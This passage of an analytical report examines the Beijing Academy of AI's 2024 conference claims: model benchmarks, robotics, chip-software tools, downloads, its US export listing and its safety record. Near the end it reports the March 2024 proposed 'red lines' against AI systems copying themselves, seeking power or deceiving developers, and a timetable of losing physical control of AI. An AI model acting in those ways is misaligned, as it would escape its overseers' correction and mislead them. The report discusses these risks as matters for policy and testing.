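Synced also says that the chat version had reached 96% of GPT-4's capabilities in Chinese language tasks and 80% overall. These figures come from AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions on which another language model grades the answers. In Li and colleagues' July table, Tele-FLM-Chat averaged 7.79 on the language questions and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 8.05. That is 97% of GPT-4's score, and the ratio for the whole test is 82%, both slightly higher than the announced figures.

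Tele-FLM-Chat's score was 65% of GPT-4's on reasoning and 57% on mathematics alone. The ratio also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. Against the June 2023 version, Tele-FLM-Chat reached 107% on language, although nobody at BAAI claimed it was better than GPT-4.

The model's weakness in mathematics is surprising, because 25,000 of the 30,000 examples used to turn the base model into a chatbot were mathematical. The team had collected a million examples but got better results from this small subset. Li and colleagues concluded that a few examples are enough to teach a model to follow instructions in ordinary language tasks, where it already has the knowledge. School-level problems did not teach the model to solve harder ones.

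A ratio of scores also doesn't show how often a model fails. If one model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90, the second has about 95% of the first one's score but makes twice as many mistakes. Points on a grading scale can differ in difficulty, and the last few may require abilities that the weaker model lacks.

Wang said that Bunny-8B, a small model for phones and similar devices, reached 87% of GPT-4o's multimodal abilities. Bunny attaches a vision component to Meta's Llama 3 8B through a small connecting network. This is the older design that Wang wanted unified models to replace. The team's original contribution was its choice of training data. *Efficient Multimodal Learning from Data-centric Perspective* (2024) explains how the team reduced 2 billion captioned images to 2 million by removing near-duplicates, discarding images with poorly matched captions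 and sampling from the rest.

That paper compares Bunny with GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o, and contains no scores for GPT-4o. Synced mentions only "multiple benchmarks", so neither account gives enough detail to reconstruct the 87%. The comparison with GPT-4V shows how much such a figure depends on the choice of benchmarks. Both models have scores on eight of the measures, and Bunny's score ranges from 80% of GPT-4V's on MMMU, the test of college-level knowledge, to 123% on a test of basic perception. The average is 101%, which, taken literally, would mean that an 8-billion-parameter model was slightly better than OpenAI's best vision model of the previous year. Without the two measures on which Bunny did best, the average falls to 95%. Bunny was strong for its size, and the paper's comparisons with models of similar size are a better guide to its quality than any percentage of an OpenAI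 model's score.

All these scores are now history, since the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Search, robots and computer use

The BGE models probably had more practical use than anything else in the report. They turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A chatbot can use these lists to find documents relevant to a question and base its answer on them, which makes it less likely to make things up. Synced says that BGE had "consistently outperformed" the equivalent models of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but gives no scores. It also says that cloud companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent offered BGE to their customers. Their offering it is better evidence than the unsupported ranking, because these companies had alternatives and some had made their own.

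The only figure given for robots was a grasping success rate above 95% in real-world experiments, including with transparent and shiny objects, which confuse depth cameras. Synced calls this "commercial-grade" but doesn't say how many objects or attempts were tested. At 95%, a robot would pick up ten objects in a row without a miss only about 60% of the time, if each attempt is independent. Whether that is good enough for commercial use depends on how serious a miss would be.

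Three other systems covered robot tasks besides grasping. SAGE handles objects with moving parts. It combines a small model that measures shapes in three dimensions with a large multimodal model that supplies knowledge of how such objects work, and it replans when an attempt fails. Open6DOR lets a person specify an object's orientation as well as its position, which matters when the object is a full cup, for example. The "6" stands for three directions of movement and three of rotation. NaVid steers a robot using a single camera and a spoken or written instruction, without a map or depth sensor. BAAI trained it on synthetic data and reported that it also worked in real buildings and outdoors.

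NaVid is the most relevant of the three to Wang's argument, since he thought a shortage of data was the main obstacle for robots and simulation is one way around it. Synced gives no success rates for any of the three. In the interview with 王 and 张, Wang said BAAI's main work on robots over the following year and a half would be to build a shared platform with universities and companies to address the lack of data and find practical uses. This suggests he saw the systems as research results rather than near-finished products.

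BAAI and the company Lingshi Zhiyuan made more specific claims about the medical robot. They said it had performed the first autonomous ultrasound scan of a human heart, pressing with less than 4 newtons of force, about the weight of a 400-gram object. Synced says the robot matched experienced doctors in accuracy and speed and was steadier, but it doesn't give the number of patients, so the comparison means little.

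Cradle, the framework for computer use, was well chosen. It lets an agent operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Most agents at the time relied on special software connections that many programs don't offer. Cradle divides the work into six parts: gathering information, reflecting on the last action, choosing the next task, managing skills, planning actions and remembering. BAAI and Kunlun Tech tried it on commercial games and on image and video editing software. Cradle was an early version of the agents that Wang expected to become the breakout use of large models.

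### Molecules and a simulated heart

OpenComplex 2 was BAAI's main example of the scientific path in Wang's forecast. It predicts the position of every atom in a complex of biological molecules, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA, carbohydrates and small molecules such as drugs. BAAI said the model could also begin to predict how a molecule folds and which alternative shapes it takes. That would be valuable because many drugs work by changing a protein's shape.

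The supporting evidence mostly concerns earlier versions. Synced cites two years at the top of CAMEO, a continuous test of structure predictions, and a win in the automated RNA category of the 2022 CASP15 competition. It says in the same sentence that OpenComplex "outperforms" models such as AlphaFold and that the results are "comparable", without specifying which version of AlphaFold. The most relevant comparison was AlphaFold 3, which covers much the same range of molecules and which DeepMind had published only a month before the conference.

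The simulated heart was supposed to run in real time, so that doctors could eventually test treatments on a digital copy of a patient's heart. Synced reports a ratio of biological time to simulation time of less than 1, which would mean that one second of heartbeat takes more than a second to simulate. The ratio is probably inverted, perhaps because of a translation error. BAAI named four hospitals as partners, but the uses it listed, such as testing drugs and preparing for surgery, were still plans.

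### Which releases followed

The Tele-FLM team publishes as CofeAI on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. The files on CofeAI's *Tele-FLM* page date from about spring 2024, before the speech. Synced said in June that Bunny's weights, code and data were already open. That was true of the earlier versions, but according to Trendshift's *Bunny*, the developers released the full data and training method for the latest versions only on 23 July.

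| Model | Status given in June 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tele-FLM-52B | Already open | Weights public since about spring 2024 |
| Tele-FLM-1T | Open "soon" | Upload began in about July 2024 |
| Bunny | Already open | Full data and method for the latest versions on 23 July 2024 |
| Emu3 | Gradual release after safety evaluations | Released on 21 October 2024 |

BAAI therefore acted on both of its outstanding promises within about four months, though the trillion-parameter release is less certain. CofeAI's *Tele-FLM-1T* page divides the weights into 75 files of about 31 gigabytes each, under a licence that permits commercial use. A version of the page from partway through the upload lists only a few of these files, which confirms that CofeAI began the release but not that it finished. The full set comes to more than 2 terabytes, so just loading the model would take about 28 of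 the 80-gigabyte chips then common in data centres. Training it further would take many more, and few of the developers BAAI hoped to help had access to a cluster that large.

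## The case for a nonprofit institute and the place of safety in it

A laboratory needs more than published weights to train or run a large model. It also needs data, tests, and software for whatever chips it can get, and companies have little reason to build these for their rivals. According to Synced, BAAI wanted to use its position as a "neutral, non-profit organization" to supply them.

Part of the case for a nonprofit institute is that it avoids duplicated work. Eight chip makers might each write the same software because none wants to depend on a version that a competitor controls. An institute that sells neither chips nor chatbots can write one version for all of them. It can also take on research that won't yield returns for ten years.

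Wang told 王 and 张 that hardware makers, suppliers, research institutes and customers had to develop humanoid robots together, because the work included collecting data, training models and making the hardware cheaper. He welcomed the joint innovation centres that Beijing, Shanghai and other places had set up. He argued for patience when he warned that people would again ask why China had no OpenAI, since an institute can keep working when investors lose interest.

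OpenAI only partly supports Wang's case. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 but created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing power. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory most often compared with OpenAI since the keynote, is a company financed by a hedge fund. Long-term funding seems to matter more than legal form, and a nonprofit can probably start a line of research more easily than it can pay for the largest training runs.

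Whether BAAI would persist through a slump in robotics is untested, because one hasn't come yet. Huanqiu (环球网) reports that the institute's June 2026 conference drew the heads of more than 15 embodied-AI companies with valuations of about 10 billion yuan.

### What FlagOpen contains

BAAI launched FlagOpen in 2023 and announced version 2.0 at the 2024 conference. The new version covers models, data, algorithms, evaluation and system software. BAAI wanted FlagOpen to become the "Linux of the large model era". Linux is the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and competing companies develop it together because they all need it and no single company owns it.

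The main new dataset, InfinityInstruct, contains requests paired with example answers, which developers use to turn a base model into a chatbot. It started with 3 million examples, and BAAI expected that tens of millions would give a base model the conversational ability of GPT-4. BAAI's experience with Tele-FLM gives some reason to doubt this, since that team got better results from 30,000 examples than from a million.

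A second dataset, IndustryCorpus, holds 3.4 terabytes of Chinese and English text from 18 industries. BAAI sorted it with 80% accuracy, so about one document in five may be under the wrong industry. To demonstrate the dataset's value, BAAI trained a medical model that improved by 20% on objective tests compared with the same model before this training. This shows that medical text helps with medicine, but not whether this corpus is better than another.

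The evaluation platform, FlagEval, had expanded from testing language models to testing audio, video and multimodal models as well. BAAI worked with education authorities on tests of school subjects, and with the Communication University of China on ways to judge generated video. It also led a working group on evaluation standards at the IEEE, the international engineering association. Neutrality is especially valuable in evaluation, because a company that grades its competitors has a conflict of interest. BAAI has a milder conflict, since it also builds models and advertises their scores.

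### One program for many chips

A large model consists of a limited set of basic calculations, or operators, such as multiplying two matrices or turning a list of scores into probabilities. Nvidia supplies fast versions of these for its own chips. Other chip makers have to produce their own, and a model won't run properly if an operator is missing. For 127 operators and 8 types of chip, programmers would need 1,016 programs. With a shared programming language, they need 127 programs and 8 compilers, each translating the programs for one type of chip.

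BAAI's operator library, FlagGems, uses a language of this kind, OpenAI's Triton. According to PyTorch (2025), the software project that most AI researchers use to build models, FlagGems intercepts a model's operator calls and substitutes Triton versions, which the compiler translates for the chip. The developer only has to add a line or two to the model's code. But a program that is fast on one chip can be slow on another, so programmers still have to tune some operators for particular hardware, and the real saving is smaller than the calculated one.

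Training one model on several makers' chips at once is harder. The chips must exchange results at every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones, and each maker's communication software usually connects only its own products. BAAI's training framework, FlagScale, lets machines with different chips write directly to each other's memory and divides the work in several ways. BAAI reported that mixed training reached more than 85% of the upper limit on performance.

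Synced doesn't define the limit. If it is the combined speed of a fast group of chips, $a$, and a slow group, $b$, then adding the slow group saves time only when

$$0.85(a+b) > a, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b > 0.18a$$

The slow group must therefore have at least about 18% of the fast group's speed, or the fast chips would finish sooner on their own. A laboratory with some Nvidia chips and a similar number of Chinese ones could often meet this condition, so 85% would be a useful result.

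FlagOS, the system that combines these parts with tools for scheduling jobs and diagnosing faults, had served more than 50 teams by June 2024. It managed over 4,600 accelerator chips of 8 types and had run for 20 months with availability above 99.5%, or at most about three days of downtime. Synced also mentions an "8x16B trillion-parameter" model that trained for over 40 days on 1,024 chips using Chinese computing resources. Eight times 16 billion is 128 billion, so a translator probably mistook the Chinese *qianyi*, "hundred billion", for a trillion.

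### Whether BAAI met its targets

In June 2024 FlagGems had 66 of the 127 operators that mainstream models required, and BAAI expected to finish the rest by the end of the year. The undated FlagGems changelog names 97 operators up to version 2.1 and gives a total of 184 for version 3.0. PyTorch reported more than 180 on 25 June 2025, so BAAI passed 127 operators less than six months after its deadline, and possibly before it. But the larger total includes custom operators, so it doesn't prove that all of the original 127 were ready.

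The number of supported chips depends on what "support" means. BAAI claims more than 20 types in the FlagOS documentation. The FlagGems documentation mentions "over 10" hardware platforms, but its table marks only nine as working, two of them partially. Training a model from start to finish is a stricter test than running a few operators. In Huanqiu's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026), BAAI reported that it had completed such training on chips from six Chinese makers and on five clusters of about a thousand chips each. One of these clusters, with chips from Hygon, trained a 32-billion-parameter multimodal model. BAAI presented this work at the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, where organizers also announced FlagOS 2.0, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

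The engineering has clearly advanced, but the comparison with Linux is still premature. Linux became a standard because companies used and improved it for their own reasons. FlagGems has joined PyTorch's list of recommended projects, and LF AI & Data (2024), the Linux Foundation's body for AI, lists BAAI as an associate member. This recognition doesn't show how many companies train their models with FlagOS.

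Public money also supports some of the adoption. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单* lists at least 14 projects for 2026 that use FlagOS or adapt products to it, including work by ModelBest on its MiniCPM models and by China Telecom's AI company. Such companies' participation is a good sign, but they might not have chosen FlagOS without the programme.

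### Downloads and start-ups

Jiang compared more than 47 million downloads of BAAI's models with 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3. The BAAI figure is a running total for everything it had published, including the BGE search models, while Llama 3 was a single family of models released eight weeks earlier. The Llama 3 figure was also out of date, since Meta (2024) had published it on 25 April, one week after the release.

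Llama 3 had been downloaded 1.2 million times in a week. Even if all downloads of BAAI's models had come after the first BGE release in August 2023, they would average only about 1.1 million a week for all the models combined. A fairer comparison is with total downloads of the Llama models, which had reached nearly 350 million by the end of August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reports rapid growth in popularity for its Llama AI models* (2024).

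By March 2025 BAAI was reporting about 600 million downloads, more than twelve times the June 2024 figure. This isn't a count of users, because a service may download the same model every time it starts a new server. BGE is part of several popular developer tools, so these automatic downloads could explain much of the growth. That would still be a success for a shared tool, but it is weak evidence of demand for BAAI's large models.

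The start-ups founded by Wudao researchers are better evidence of the institute's influence. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest had also worked on it. BAAI can't take all the credit, since these researchers had strong ties to Tsinghua University and Zhipu was founded in 2019, before Wudao. BAAI added a joint project and computing power on a scale that few universities could offer. The departures also show a weakness of this kind of institute, which has to compete for staff with the founders it trained.

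### Open models from companies

The heads of those three companies and Baichuan discussed open and closed research on the June 2024 panel with Wang, but Synced doesn't report who took which side. The question divided the industry. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) reports that Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360, had called the idea that open models were inferior "nonsense". Zhipu, Baichuan and ModelBest had already released the weights of some models, while Moonshot kept its own closed. Open weights attract developers, but they also let competitors sell access to a model without having paid to train it.

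Moonshot adopted open weights in 2025, and Chinese companies now release the strongest open-weight models themselves. This seriously weakens the case for BAAI to publish models, and the institute seems to have accepted that, since it no longer researches pure language models. The case for its shared tools is less affected, because each new open model needs adapting to each kind of chip, and the company that trained it may not want to do this for every chip maker. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially, the community around FlagOS adapted it to four Chinese chips.

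The tools also depend on companies, including American ones. FlagOS builds on Triton, PyTorch and Nvidia's training software Megatron-LM. A neutral institute can connect such projects and extend them to other hardware without replacing them.

### State backing and the Entity List

The other objection is that a state-backed institute isn't neutral. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) records that a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening of the 2023 conference. But an institute can be neutral between companies without being independent of the government. Public money is a normal way to pay for infrastructure, and open code lets rivals check whether the software favours one of them. The government still influences what the institute works on, and software that reduces dependence on Nvidia serves Chinese industrial policy as well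 as Chinese developers.

The US government treated BAAI as a security risk, and on 25 March 2025 put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". It said the two had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

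The notice gives no examples and doesn't separate what BAAI did from what the company did, although it lists almost adjoining addresses for them on one floor of a Beijing building. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe", which is lower than proof, so the public record doesn't establish the military work. Even so, suppliers need a licence for everything covered by US export rules, including some foreign-made products, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

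Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI called the decision a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. The institute described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that shares its results with the world. "Non-governmental" may fit its legal status, but it leaves out the support of the city and ministry. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the institute also compared AI to electricity, as a resource for all humanity. Neither report quotes a direct answer to the allegation about defence work. Openness alone can't refute that allegation, because an institute can publish most of its research and still do some for the military.

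BAAI's nonprofit status did not keep it from being listed. Nor did that status single it out, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had already listed Zhipu in January. The listing makes software for Chinese chips more important to BAAI, but it did not end the institute's work with American open-source projects. PyTorch welcomed FlagGems three months after BAAI was listed. US export rules generally don't cover software that is already public.

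### The record on safety

BAAI also defended itself by pointing to its part in international dialogues on AI safety, and its record supported this. The 2023 conference paid particular attention to risks and ethics, and its speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all of whom had warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers.

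The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that the American listing would make this kind of cooperation harder, but some contact has continued. Huanqiu names Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT among the institutions represented at the 2026 conference, and HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) mentions a keynote on AI safety by Whitfield Diffie, an inventor of public-key cryptography.

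At the June 2024 conference, the broadest treatment of risk was the timetable that Huang Tiejun recalled in 2026. It has five levels above a starting point:

| Level | State of AI | Timing, as of 2026 | Risk or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below human cognition | Past | Misuse and abuse |
| 1 | Superhuman cognition | Now | People give up effort or learn to trust AI rationally |
| 2 | Superhuman in a physical body | About 2035 | People can no longer control it physically |
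| 3 | Consciousness | None given | "Rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Self-awareness | None given | Humans may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Free of human knowledge and brain-like design | None given | AI may explore the universe alone |

Huang ties the danger to consciousness in the upper levels of the scheme. Many safety researchers would disagree, because a capable system with the wrong goals could do great harm without being conscious. The red lines avoid this dispute because they name things a system might do, which developers can at least try to test for. Huang's scheme is more useful as a warning about timing. It places the loss of physical control at the stage when AI with a physical body surpasses people, and BAAI's research is meant to produce AI that can act in the physical world.

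The accounts of Wang's speech don't establish his view of these risks. They include no statement from him about them, but they quote or paraphrase only a small part of what he said.

BAAI promised to evaluate Emu3's safety before open-sourcing it. Synced doesn't report which dangers the institute would test for or what result would have delayed the release. For an image and video generator of that size, the likely concerns were fake or abusive pictures rather than the red lines. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

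BAAI also contributed evaluation data and models to the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's media and technology regulator set up to develop open tools for testing AI. Synced doesn't describe what the data measured. Most of the test sets it names measure ability, such as writing code or understanding long videos. The closest to safety is HalluDial, which BAAI made with Peking University to test whether models invent facts in conversation. It contains more than 18,000 rounds of dialogue and 140,000 responses. None of the named sets tests for deception, self-copying or the other behaviours that the scientists in Beijing had wanted to rule out three months earlier.
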